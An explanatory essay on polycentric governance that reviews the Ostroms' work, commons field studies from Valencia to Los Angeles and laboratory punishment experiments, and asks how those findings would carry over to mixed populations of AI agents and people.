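# Governing mixed populations of AI agents and humans without a single coordinator

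## What polycentric governance means and what AI agents change

Polycentric governance is rule by several partly independent authorities that overlap and adjust to one another, with none in charge of all the rest. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying it, first in American cities and later in fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. AI agents are systems built on an AI model that plan and take actions, such as buying things or sending messages, with little step-by-step human direction. They now deal with people, companies and one another across platforms and borders that no single body oversees. Whether the Ostroms' findings about people apply to such a mixed population is an open question.

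Even a small purchase can involve several authorities. Suppose a woman in Leeds tells her agent to buy a motor for a 1970s sewing machine. The agent finds one for £48 from a repairer in Porto who sells through a Portuguese marketplace, and pays with her card. The motor that arrives fits a different model. The seller says the listing was accurate. The buyer says she asked her agent for the right part, but the seller never saw her instructions. The marketplace can order a refund under its own terms, and her bank may be able to reverse the payment whatever the marketplace decides. English and Portuguese law may both apply to the sale, but few people would go to court over £48. If the marketplace sides with the seller and the bank with the buyer, neither of them can easily find an authority to settle which decision stands.

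### From Los Angeles to the Nobel lecture

The word "polycentric" came into political science from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) recounts that Polanyi's model in 1951 was the scientific community. Researchers choose their own problems and adjust to one another's results, and no authority could direct them towards a truth that nobody yet knows.

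Ten years later, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren applied the idea to cities in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. Reformers complained that a place like Los Angeles had "too many governments and not enough government", and wanted to merge its cities, counties and special districts into one. The three authors called that ideal Gargantua. They objected that a playground concerns a neighbourhood while smog covers a whole region, and a government sized for one will handle the other badly. Among arrangements that already worked, they cited the Lakewood Plan, which began in 1954. Under it, small new cities bought their services from Los Angeles County, including police patrols priced by the car, and could instead hire someone else or do the work themselves. They wrote that whether formally independent bodies form a working system is an empirical question in each case.

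Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues then tested the idea on police departments. Starting in Indianapolis, they compared small suburban forces with the big-city department serving similar adjacent neighbourhoods, and they later surveyed residents of 109 cities. According to Aligica and Tarko, areas with a mix of small, medium and large departments generally did better than those with only one or two large ones. Ostrom's best-known work concerned common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater basins, which are hard to fence off and which each user depletes for the others.

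In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016) names the 1961 article and Elinor Ostrom's lecture for the Nobel memorial prize in economics, published in 2010, as the clearest statements of this school. In the lecture, Ostrom connected the work on cities with the work on fisheries and irrigation, and argued that people keep order through many arrangements that are neither a market nor a single government. McGinnis's own definition has three parts. Several centres of authority (bodies that make or enforce rules for some of the participants) have overlapping responsibilities; they adjust to one another and often make new agreements; and a regular social order results that leaves groups able to govern themselves. He calls this an ideal, and he thinks real systems tend to suffer from unequal power, slow piecemeal change, complexity, gaps between groups, failures of coordination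 and unclear values. Citizens may also struggle to work out which official to blame, and the seller in Porto faces a similar difficulty.

### No coordinator and no arbiter

The 1961 article allows for central mechanisms, though readers can easily take it for a defence of order without any centre. It says that separate governments might come to behave as a system by taking account of each other as competitors, by making contracts and cooperating, or by having "recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". A later reprint replaces "central" with "mediating", which softens the phrase, but the rest of the argument still favours some central means of resolving conflicts. Arrangements for this "must be available", according to the article, wherever one government's actions spill over onto another's territory, with sanctions behind them if necessary.

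Their main example was water. When municipal suppliers in southern California quarrelled over the underground basins from which they all pumped, they always went to the state courts, which became the primary authorities on such conflicts. Ostrom and colleagues thought local officials preferred judges because judges interfere least. A court takes one case at a time, the parties define the issues, and the judge does not go on to manage the water supply. But courts could not provide more water. To bring in new supplies, the cities had to bargain, and they did much of it through voluntary bodies such as the League of California Cities. Officials worked hard to reach near-unanimity there, partly because otherwise the state legislature would decide for them.

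In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) conceded that the earlier article had "seriously neglected" the general system of rules within which the separate authorities act. He named three conditions necessary for a polycentric system to perform efficiently: units of government that match the scale of the problems, cooperation where it benefits everyone involved, and a way to resolve conflicts among the units. On his account, a political system was polycentric because no single office held an ultimate monopoly of legitimate force. He still thought rules needed force behind them, since laws, he wrote, never enforce themselves.

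Lacking a single coordinator is different from lacking a common arbiter. The first means that nobody directs all the participants, and the second that no authority can make a decision which every party to a dispute accepts, or can be made to accept, as final. Southern California had no coordinator but did have an arbiter. Disputes are harder to settle in a population that has neither, because the losing party can look for another venue that will rule the other way, and there is no prospect of a final ruling to push people to settle beforehand. The success of polycentric cities is therefore weak evidence about how polycentric governance would work without a common arbiter.

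The sewing-machine motor falls somewhere in between. A court could perhaps bind both buyer and seller, but going to court would cost many times what the motor is worth, so in practice their situation is not much different from having no arbiter.

### The eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom compared shared resources that their users had managed successfully for a long time with others that had failed. She found eight broad features common to the lasting cases, which she called design principles, but no particular rules that worked everywhere. The field evidence for these principles comes from groups of people, and each principle depends on something about the participants that is already true in a fishing village without anyone having to arrange it.

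| Principle, in plain words | What it assumes about the participants |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. | They have stable identities, so an outsider cannot walk back in under a new name. |
| 2. Rules that fit the place: limits on use suit local conditions, and those who gain more contribute more. | They have time to learn the conditions before the conditions change. |
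| 3. A say in the rules: most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them. | Their numbers are limited, and nobody can multiply their own voice. |
| 4. Monitoring: the users, or people answerable to them, check both conduct and the state of the resource. | They act at a pace that a human observer can follow. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start very low and rise if the same user offends again. | The offender comes back, and under the same name. |
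| 6. Accessible dispute venues: users can settle quarrels quickly, cheaply and close to home. | Their quarrels are few enough for people to hear, and they expect to meet again. |
| 7. Recognition: the government accepts the users' right to make rules for themselves. | They form a group that some government can identify. |
| 8. Nested layers: where a resource belongs to a larger system, small bodies sit inside larger ones. | Trouble spreads slowly enough for the larger bodies to respond. |

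The last two principles concern arrangements outside the group. McGinnis reads Elinor Ostrom as concluding that a self-governing community was likely to last only inside a wider polycentric system, one with several ways of making decisions and resolving conflicts at different levels. The villages' success therefore does not show that a group can govern itself without institutions above it.

### What an AI agent is, and three levels of shared governance

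*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the kind of agent now in use. The agent is built on a large language model, an AI model that takes instructions in ordinary language. Software runs the model in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through a tool such as a website or a payment service, observes the result and plans again. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers once. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A principal can run many instances of the same agent at once, each with its own task and record of what has happened so far.

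Reid and colleagues classify the settings in which agents meet by the minimum governance that any two agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them, as when an insurer's agents pass claims to one another. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and accept common rules, either agreed among themselves or set by a mediating party. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common governing body. Reid and colleagues advise starting there from the assumption that a stranger's agent may be hostile.

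These levels correspond fairly well to which of the two authorities, coordinator and arbiter, is missing. Singular governance has a coordinator. Federated governance has no coordinator with power over everyone's agents, but the shared rules can supply an arbiter. Open environments start with neither, although a court can still act against a principal it can find. In the report, "polycentric governance" mostly means what participants build in open environments by voluntarily adopting shared standards for identity and reputation. The Ostroms used the term more broadly, to include institutions such as the California courts, which were not voluntary for anyone who got sued.

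The purchase in Leeds is hard to classify. If the marketplace admits agents under rules written for them, the purchase is federated. If the agent logs in as the woman, the marketplace treats it as a human customer, and no agreed rule about agents applies. Reid and colleagues warn organisations about this second case, in which customers' agents start using a service designed for humans without anyone having decided that they should. However, their analysis is mainly about agents dealing with other agents, and is less useful to a human seller who finds that the buyer is an agent.

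### What AI agents change

Speed is the most obvious difference. Reid and colleagues point out that a failure can spread through a system of agents before a person has time to step in, and that procedures that pass problems up to a human reviewer soon become overloaded. Speed also weakens graduated sanctions, though less obviously. A mild first penalty works as a warning only if there is a pause between the first offence and the second, and an agent can place hundreds of orders before anyone has read the first complaint.

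The number of agents also no longer tracks the number of people. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents each. At that ratio, the principle that participants should have a say in the rules has no obvious meaning. Many agents are also copies. A flaw in one specification appears in every instance, so thousands of agents can fail in the same way on the same day, which a workforce of separate employees does not do. Correcting the specification could likewise correct every instance, provided that whoever controls it wants to.

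Agents can change names easily, so dismissing one that cheats does not stop it from joining the next deal under another name. One party can also run many accounts that appear to be independent participants, which is known as a Sybil attack. These accounts can vouch for one another until strangers take them for well-reviewed traders. The open internet still largely lacks the identity and reputation systems that might prevent this.

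Part of the appeal of having many authorities is that one can catch another's mistakes, but shared underlying models can weaken this safeguard. Reid and colleagues note that agents built on the same model share its blind spots, and that in open environments nobody can check how widespread this is. A marketplace, a bank and an arbitrator might be legally separate yet all rely on the same model to read complaints. Their shared blind spots would then be a new reason to answer no to the question from 1961 of whether formally independent centres really function independently.

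The most hopeful difference is that an agent has a principal behind it. A penalty that has no effect on software can still cost its owner money, and Reid and colleagues want every agent to have an identifiable party answerable for what it does. They also think many ordinary practices from human organisations carry over, such as keeping audit trails and never letting one actor both propose and approve a payment. But an agent may interpret an instruction in a way its principal never intended, or pass the work to further agents. In the Leeds case, it is not clear whether the mistake lay in the request, in the agent's reading of it or in the listing, and who should pay depends on which it was.

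### Where to begin

Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, recommend a polycentric approach with people at its centre. They want authority spread over many bodies, local experiments under human supervision, a record of the goals people set for their agents, and audits led by people. They say the solution proposed most often is a system of identity, registration and licensing for agents, run largely by software, and they worry that each new layer of automatic control leaves less room for human decisions. They also accept that machines act far faster than people can oversee, and that oversight must become continuous and rely more on technology. They leave mostly open how audits led by people would keep up.

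Others would build the infrastructure first, or at least give it top priority. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from September 2026, calls for standard agent IDs and registries, continuous monitoring, automatic containment that acts as fast as the agents do, incident reports, and liability rules. Reid and colleagues give the strongest reason for starting there, which is that nobody can attribute an action to anyone without identity. On that view, graduated sanctions cannot begin until agents have persistent identities.

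The two camps disagree less than they seem to, mainly over who runs the registry. A registry that many authorities can consult does not have to govern anybody, and it could be part of the general system of rules that Vincent Ostrom thought the 1961 article had missed. But if its operator can remove agents without appeal, the registry becomes a centre of authority itself, possibly the dominant one. Voluntary registration has a different problem, because the agents most likely to cheat have the least reason to join.

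## Field studies of people governing shared resources

Elinor Ostrom arrived at the design principles mostly by reading other people's fieldwork. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), she read detailed studies of fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems to learn how many people used each resource, how heavily they relied on it, and which rules they actually followed, which often differed from the official ones. She strongly doubted that even the successful groups had found the best possible solution, but many had kept a resource in use for generations without ruining it or fighting over it.

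### Taking turns with water in Valencia

Near Valencia in eastern Spain, the river Turia feeds eight main canals that water about 16,000 hectares, mostly in plots smaller than a hectare. When water is low, as it usually is, the farmers along each channel take it in a fixed order. A farmer whose turn has come can take as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If his gate is still shut when the water arrives, he has to wait for the next round. So he works near the canal as his turn approaches, and can check whether the farmers ahead of him are cheating with almost no extra effort.

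The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals, and they watch the ditch-riders too. The farmers on each canal elect one of their own as syndic, who supervises the ditch-riders and can lose the post for handling the water unfairly. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals meet outside the cathedral as a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas. Nobody brings a lawyer, and many people come to watch. A presiding officer questions those involved, and the court decides at once, without the syndic whose canal is in dispute. It applies that canal's rules, so the seven canals share a court while each keeps its own rules.

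The best figures on fines come from Castellón, a similar irrigated area where books of fines survive for 1443 (441 fines) and 1486 (499 fines). Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% concerned water that the farmer had no right to, and the others were for harm such as flooding a road. The rules allowed heavy fines, but officials usually charged a few pennies at most, depending on the offence and probably on what the farmer could afford. Ostrom thought small fines sensible, because a harsh fine for one theft in a desperate week would turn a normally honest farmer against the system. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser one-third, so both had a reason to act.

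These records are better evidence for mild penalties than for rising ones. Escalation is clearer in the Japanese villages that Ostrom also discussed, where the penalty depended on the offender's past behaviour. A village "detective" who caught someone cutting plants on the commons too early might just demand some cash or sake, whereas the worst offenders risked ostracism or even banishment. One detective caught thirty people cutting early, including the heads of leading households, because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their vegetables. The village fined them but had them pay the fine as a donation to the school. Under a rigid schedule of penalties, they would have been treated as ordinary thieves even though they were disagreeing with the rule.

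Historians of Valencia now think Ostrom overstated the farmers' independence. *Not only peasants* (2017) denies that the old irrigation communities are examples of either continuity or self-rule. In 1493, for instance, the Favara canal community appointed three representatives, all of them knights and lords. A medieval royal law required municipal governments to make sure canal officials did their work, and in 1597 Favara's new rules needed the endorsement of the kingdom's governor. Peris-Albentosa's *Las huertas valencianas* (2015) compares Ostrom's account and two earlier ones with research since the 1980s, and also describes the users' autonomy as tied to municipal institutions. These findings make it harder to defend the idea that the farmers managed without outside authority, though the details of how they watched one another can still be correct.

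### Groundwater and the courts in Los Angeles

The groundwater basins around Los Angeles were clearly subject to outside authority. California law gave one kind of right to people who owned land above a basin and another to those who pumped the water for use elsewhere. Which right took priority depended partly on whether the basin had held surplus water over the previous five years, and nobody knew if it had. Lawyers therefore told their clients to pump what they needed and defend their right to it later.

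In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the thirty other producers combined. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut, failed, and in 1937 sued the others. A referee for the court reported in 1943 that the producers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could safely yield 21,900. (An acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) Before the lawsuit, the race to pump would have continued if talks failed, but now a judge would divide the water, and no one could predict who would lose most. Within six months all but two of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut back in equal proportion. The judge adopted it in 1944, and an appeal failed.

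West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case. The lawsuit there involved about 500 parties, and salt water was ruining the coastal wells while producers inland felt safe. The water producers set up an association that paid for technical studies and shared the results with all its members. They also wrote an interim agreement under which no signer had to reduce pumping until the holders of 80% of the rights had signed, so nobody risked cutting back alone.

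The city of Hawthorne refused to sign the agreement. Its leaders thought a city's need for water should come before industry's, and they saw it as a way for industrial producers to take water rights that belonged to public use. Hawthorne kept pumping more than its allotment and saved at least $100,000, while its neighbours paid for more expensive imported water. The court's final judgment in 1961 bound Hawthorne anyway, and the city complied after losing its appeals.

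A court-appointed watermaster monitors each basin. The pumpers pay two-thirds of the watermaster's costs and can ask the court to appoint a different watermaster. Every pumper reports its yearly total and receives everyone else's, and the watermaster can check the meters. The watermaster tries to stay neutral and leaves lawsuits to the other right-holders. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster described its conduct over several pages of the annual report, and the company soon complied. Publicity worked less well on new pumpers who had never bought rights, and the other pumpers had to take them to court.

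Limits on pumping did not refill the ground, so in 1959 voters in West Basin and neighbouring Central Basin created a district that could tax pumping and buy water to do so. The county did the physical work under contract, and the watermaster shared its records. In 1966 the district's only supplier, the Metropolitan Water District, announced a large price rise, and the district turned to the county's sanitation agencies for treated waste water. By 1987 the treated water cost the district about $8 an acre-foot, compared with $153 for Metropolitan's. Having a second source protected the district against a monopolist. No single body ran the whole system, but every agency and pumper in it was subject to the same state courts.

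### Why the Mojave failed

The Mojave region, to the northeast, had the same courts and hired a lawyer who had worked on the West and Central Basin cases. In 1966 the Mojave Water Agency began a lawsuit to settle water rights across the whole region, which contained fifteen basins, some connected and some separate. The agency treated them as one overdrawn basin, although a state report two years earlier had found no overdraft in two of the larger parts. It sought a settlement with the biggest pumpers, and the many small ones fought back. After several recall elections, the agency suspended the suit in 1974. When Ostrom wrote, pumping was still unlimited, and other parts of southern California were using the 50,800 acre-feet of imported water that the region could have claimed each year.

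According to Ostrom, the people of the Mojave lacked a shared understanding of the problem, never broke it into parts they could deal with separately, and never formed a voluntary association in which to debate it. A court could not make them willing to agree, although it could make an agreement binding.

### What the pooled cases show

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book, because a handful of cases could support almost any list of principles. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical works averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from general arguments. The team also coded 77 cases for success or failure and for each principle, splitting three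 of the principles in two. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals below vary.

| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
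| A say in the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Accessible dispute venues | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Recognition by the government | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every association is positive, and all but the one for nested layers are statistically significant at the 5% level. The sharpest contrast is in whom the monitors answer to. More than a third of the failures had monitors, but only one of the nine failures with information on accountability had monitors who belonged to the group or answered to it. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that illustrate this. In one, households paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and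 people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. Having a venue for settling disputes seems less decisive, since more than half of the failures had one.

These are correlations, and in some cases the causation may run the other way. Among 95 community forests in India, those in worse condition were more likely to have guards, apparently because villagers hired them after seeing damage. The evidence for graduated sanctions is fairly thin, covering only 36 cases, and some researchers doubt that close communities need them. In one district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time reaching consensus over water. Family ties, shared work, churches and savings clubs also held them together, and strangers trading through agents would not have these.

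Most of the successes had many of the principles at once, so counting them one by one can mislead. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter test of success, which required the resource to be in good condition and its users to be free of serious conflict and distrust. Of the eleven principles and half-principles on their list, successful cases had 8.7 on average and the others had 4.3. No principle was enough by itself. The most telling pair was rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions, which often appeared together in successes and rarely in failures. Adding graduated sanctions further improved the odds of success.

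The best combination of principles also varied with the resource. Clear rules about who could use the resource seemed to matter more for fish, which move about, and monitoring seemed to matter more for forests and irrigation canals. But Baggio and colleagues had enough information to code every principle in only 27 cases, and their results became less reliable when they filled the gaps with assumptions. In fisheries, information on graduated sanctions was missing from 60% of the cases. The general finding that principles work in clusters is therefore much more reliable than any claim about which exact combination works best.

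### Overlapping police departments

Nearly all this evidence is about user groups, and little of it bears on several public authorities operating side by side. The police studies by Ostrom and her Indiana colleagues do. Besides comparing small and large forces in similar neighbourhoods, they examined how policing worked across eighty metropolitan areas. They found largely a division of labour where reformers had seen a tangle. Two departments seldom provided the same service to the same residents. Small and medium-sized departments did well at patrol and at answering calls, while it made sense for a few larger organisations to run the crime laboratories and radio systems.

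The studies are strong evidence against the assumption that one big authority must do better than many small ones. They are less informative about what happens when authorities disagree, because the departments mostly divided the work and seldom made conflicting decisions on the same matter. The departments also operated under state law. Their residents rarely faced the problem of the buyer in Leeds, whose bank and marketplace reach opposite conclusions.

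### Objections to the field evidence

Ostrom chose Valencia and the Japanese villages because their institutions had lasted, but old institutions could share features unrelated to their survival. She responded by studying failures too. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) reports that many local communities have governed resources well for long periods while others have failed to prevent overuse. The failures in the pooled data answer the objection better because they can be compared with the successes. Even so, a researcher who knows that a village succeeded may look harder for rules that explain it, and the coders relied on such researchers' judgements.

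Critics also suspect that the principles work only in small groups of similar people. The political scientists Singleton and Taylor argued that Ostrom's successes depended mainly on a community whose members could all hurt one another. But group size alone does not explain the results. About 400 fishers worked from Bodrum in Turkey, fewer than the number of parties in West Basin, and they failed to agree on any effective limits. They belonged to six groups with different boats and interests, from trawler crews to charter operators, and almost any limit would have favoured some over others. West Basin's pumpers had conflicting interests as well, but nineteen of them took about 85% of the water, so a deal among relatively few could cover most of the pumping.

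The state's role in these cases is the most serious obstacle to applying the findings where no common arbiter exists. Ostrom replied that the pumpers in Los Angeles designed the solution themselves and used public institutions to bind one another, rather than having officials impose it. The record supports her, but pumpers in the Raymond Basin reached agreement only after a lawsuit had made disagreement dangerous, and Hawthorne held out until a court stopped it. In Bodrum the state made things worse by encouraging the building of trawlers and rarely enforcing the rule requiring them to stay three miles offshore. The field studies show that people can write good rules without a coordinator, but not that those rules would have held without a final authority.

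Unequal power is a problem even where self-government works. McGinnis (2011), in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance*, points out that some groups can organise far more easily than others, and that organised groups tend to push burdens onto those who cannot respond. They may also use a public authority to make it harder for rivals to organise. He wants governments to protect the right of groups to govern themselves and to step in when a group fails, much as they do when markets fail. This is a reasonable reply, but it again depends on the state. Cox and colleagues report a related worry about the principle that users should have a say in the rules, which is that powerful people may take over the decisions while the meetings continue.

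Evidence from villages may also be a poor guide to anything much larger. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, but think it plausible that fair sharing of costs, accessible dispute venues, participation and nested layers of governance would still help at larger scales. However, links to outside markets often weakened cooperation in other studies they reviewed, which is a reason for caution. People who can earn a living elsewhere have less to lose when the local arrangement collapses. The same is true from the start for an AI agent that can trade on a hundred other marketplaces.

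To explain why such systems last, McGinnis stresses running costs and use. Setting up a new authority costs more than keeping one going, so people will normally turn to an existing body if it can handle their problem. Institutions tend to survive if people use them often and decline if they don't. Valencia's court has a steady supply of water disputes, but a venue for rare disputes between strangers would need some other reason for people to keep funding it.

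### How fast, and among how many

Monitoring in these cases happened at a slow pace. Castellón had about 1,000 irrigators, and if a full rotation took two weeks, each had roughly 25 chances a year to steal water, or about 25,000 in total, against about 200 recorded thefts. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, farmers followed the rules about 97% of the time. In Los Angeles, monitoring meant an annual report, and the basins started with anywhere from about 30 pumpers in Raymond Basin to about 750 well owners in Central Basin.

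Sanctions were even slower. Officials in Castellón imposed more than one fine a day across the whole community, but two-thirds of the people fined in a given year were fined only once. Offenders usually had days or weeks to reconsider before their next turn to take water, while the Moneta Water Company had a couple of years.

Dispute venues varied the most. Valencia's court meets weekly to hear cases from seven canals that serve thousands of farms, and it decides each case on the spot. The California lawsuits, which settled who owned what, took much longer. The Raymond Basin case had 32 parties and took seven years, while the West Basin case had about 500 and took eighteen years, including Hawthorne's appeals. Central Basin was the largest of the three, but its case took only four years because its pumpers had gathered most of the facts and agreed on the kind of settlement they wanted before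 anyone sued.

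## Laboratory experiments on punishment among people

The effect of penalties is hard to isolate in field studies, because villages that fine offenders also hold meetings and elect guards, and their residents expect to stay neighbours. Economists have tried to isolate it in the laboratory by having strangers play a simple game for real money, with and without peer punishment. Under peer punishment, a player can spend some of their own money to reduce another player's earnings.

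### Two games and their payoffs

Players in a public goods game are tempted to give too little. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) used a typical version in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. A player who gives g tokens when the group gives G in total therefore earns 20 − g + 0.4G. Each token given costs the giver a net 0.6 tokens but returns 1.6 to the group as a whole. The players then see what everyone gave and can punish one another. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target.

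| What happens in the round | Player A earns | Each of the others earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives anything | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| All four give 20 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| A gives nothing, the others give 20 | 44 | 24 | 116 |
| The same, and each of the others spends 2 tokens to punish A | 26 | 22 | 92 |

A is a free-rider, someone who benefits without contributing. Free-riding earns A 12 tokens more than cooperating if nobody punishes, and 6 fewer if the others do. But the punishment destroys 24 tokens. If A gives everything from then on, the group gains 12 tokens a round and needs two rounds to recover the loss. In a shorter game, the group would have earned more by not punishing A.

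In the common-pool game, players are tempted to take too much from a shared resource. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each. A token in a safe investment pays 1. A token in the shared resource pays 5 minus a tenth of the total number of tokens the group puts there, much as each extra fishing boat reduces every boat's catch. If everyone puts in 5, each of those tokens pays 3 and each player earns 20. A player who then puts in all 10 earns 25, while the others drop to 17.5 each. If each player keeps adjusting to the others to maximize their own earnings, they settle at 8 tokens each and earn 16.4. If everyone puts in all 10, the resource pays no more than the safe investment, and each player earns 10.

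### Talk, punishment and both together

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this in a larger common-pool game with groups of eight. Some groups could talk, some could pay to fine one another, and some could do both.

Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other earned about 21% of the most that the resource could yield over the safe investment. Fines alone raised this to 37%, but only 9% was left after subtracting what players spent on fining and lost to fines. Groups that could talk repeatedly but not enforce their agreements reached 73%. Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt fines did best, keeping about 90% after costs. However, these groups chose fines rather than being assigned them, and players who can agree on a system of fines may be more cooperative to begin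 with.

*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a later experiment using a public goods game in which the gain from an extra contribution varied, as it usually does outside the laboratory. Punishment did not increase cooperation, whether or not the players could also make informal agreements. Agreements without punishment increased cooperation considerably.

### Anger at free-riders

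The players in the 1992 experiment stayed together for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations, so those who imposed fines might eventually earn the money back. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999; journal version 2000) tested whether people would punish without that prospect. In Zurich, 112 students played the public goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some kept the same three partners throughout, while others joined a new random group each round and had almost no chance of knowingly meeting anyone again. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten.

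Many of the students punished strangers, even in the last round, which a player who cared only about money would never do. This punishment raised contributions sharply.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

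Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, which suggests that free-riders expected it. Actual punishment also raised contributions. Among partners, a player punished for giving less than everything gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average.

Earnings took longer to improve. In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Partners earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round on, and strangers only from the ninth.

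Fehr and Gächter thought anger was the reason people punished. They asked 33 people who had not played to imagine meeting someone who gave 2 when the rest of the group gave between 14 and 18. Their anger averaged 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the others had given only 3 to 7, the average was 3.8 for the same contribution. People who imagined being the free-rider expected slightly more anger than the others reported feeling. The threat of punishment was therefore believable without anyone announcing it, because everyone knew how people tend to react. An AI agent told to minimise its principal's costs would have no similar reason to pay to punish a stranger.

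A shared history also increased giving. In the last round, partners gave 50% more than strangers, although both faced the same payoffs. Partners had settled on a standard over nine rounds, which strangers never did. An agent that starts each task without a record of earlier ones would be in much the same position as the strangers.

### Revenge, and punishing the generous

Herrmann and colleagues ran their version of the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found that people in some places punished generous players as well as free-riders. They call punishment antisocial when the target gave at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne and common in Muscat and Athens, where it largely cancelled the benefit of being able to punish. When punishment was available, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 18.0 tokens in Boston and from 4.9 to 14.1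 in Melbourne, but barely changed in Muscat, from 10.0 to 9.9, and fell from 6.4 to 5.7 in Athens. Punishment increased cooperation in eleven cities and made no clear difference in the other five.

Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment. Across the cities as a whole, players who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect high contributors. Shame may also explain part of the difference between cities. Punished free-riders gave more afterwards in some cities than in others, perhaps because they were more ashamed of having given little.

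In these experiments and in Zurich, players who punished were anonymous. In 2008 the economist Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage in which players could see who had punished them and punish them in return. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. But nobody can hold an anonymous punisher to account. Valencia's farmers avoided the problem by having elected officials punish rule-breakers, since the officials did not have to face an angry neighbour alone.

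Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in those where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions and formal law work better together. With only 16 groups of students, the comparison cannot show that weak courts cause people to punish the generous. If the interpretation is right, though, peer punishment is least reliable in places without dependable courts, where people would need it most. The players were also strangers, and people who are suspicious of strangers may behave differently among neighbours.

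### Choosing to live under sanctions

In most of these experiments, the researcher decides whether players can punish. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose in an experiment published in 2006. In each of 30 rounds, 84 people chose whether to join a group with sanctions or one without, and they could see how members of both groups were doing. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90% did, and they were contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed. Giberson, in *Punish or Perish?*, quotes the team calling the sanctioning institution the "undisputed winner".

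This experiment is the closest of the classic ones to a polycentric system, since people could leave one set of rules for another. Leaving did not undermine the sanctions, because those who left joined a group where there was little left to exploit. A cheating agent that could move to other marketplaces would have better options. Each player was also under only one set of rules at a time, so two authorities could never make conflicting decisions about the same player.

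### When punishment is worth its cost

Laboratories used different group sizes, numbers of rounds and costs of punishment, so it was hard to tell which of these explained their conflicting results. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, testing 360 combinations of them on 7,100 people. Groups had 2 to 20 players, and games lasted 1 to 30 rounds.

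Punishment increased average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everyone contributes fully. In a second set of experiments, with more groups in each setting, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a borderline result that could be due to chance. The effect in that second set varied widely between settings. Punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another.

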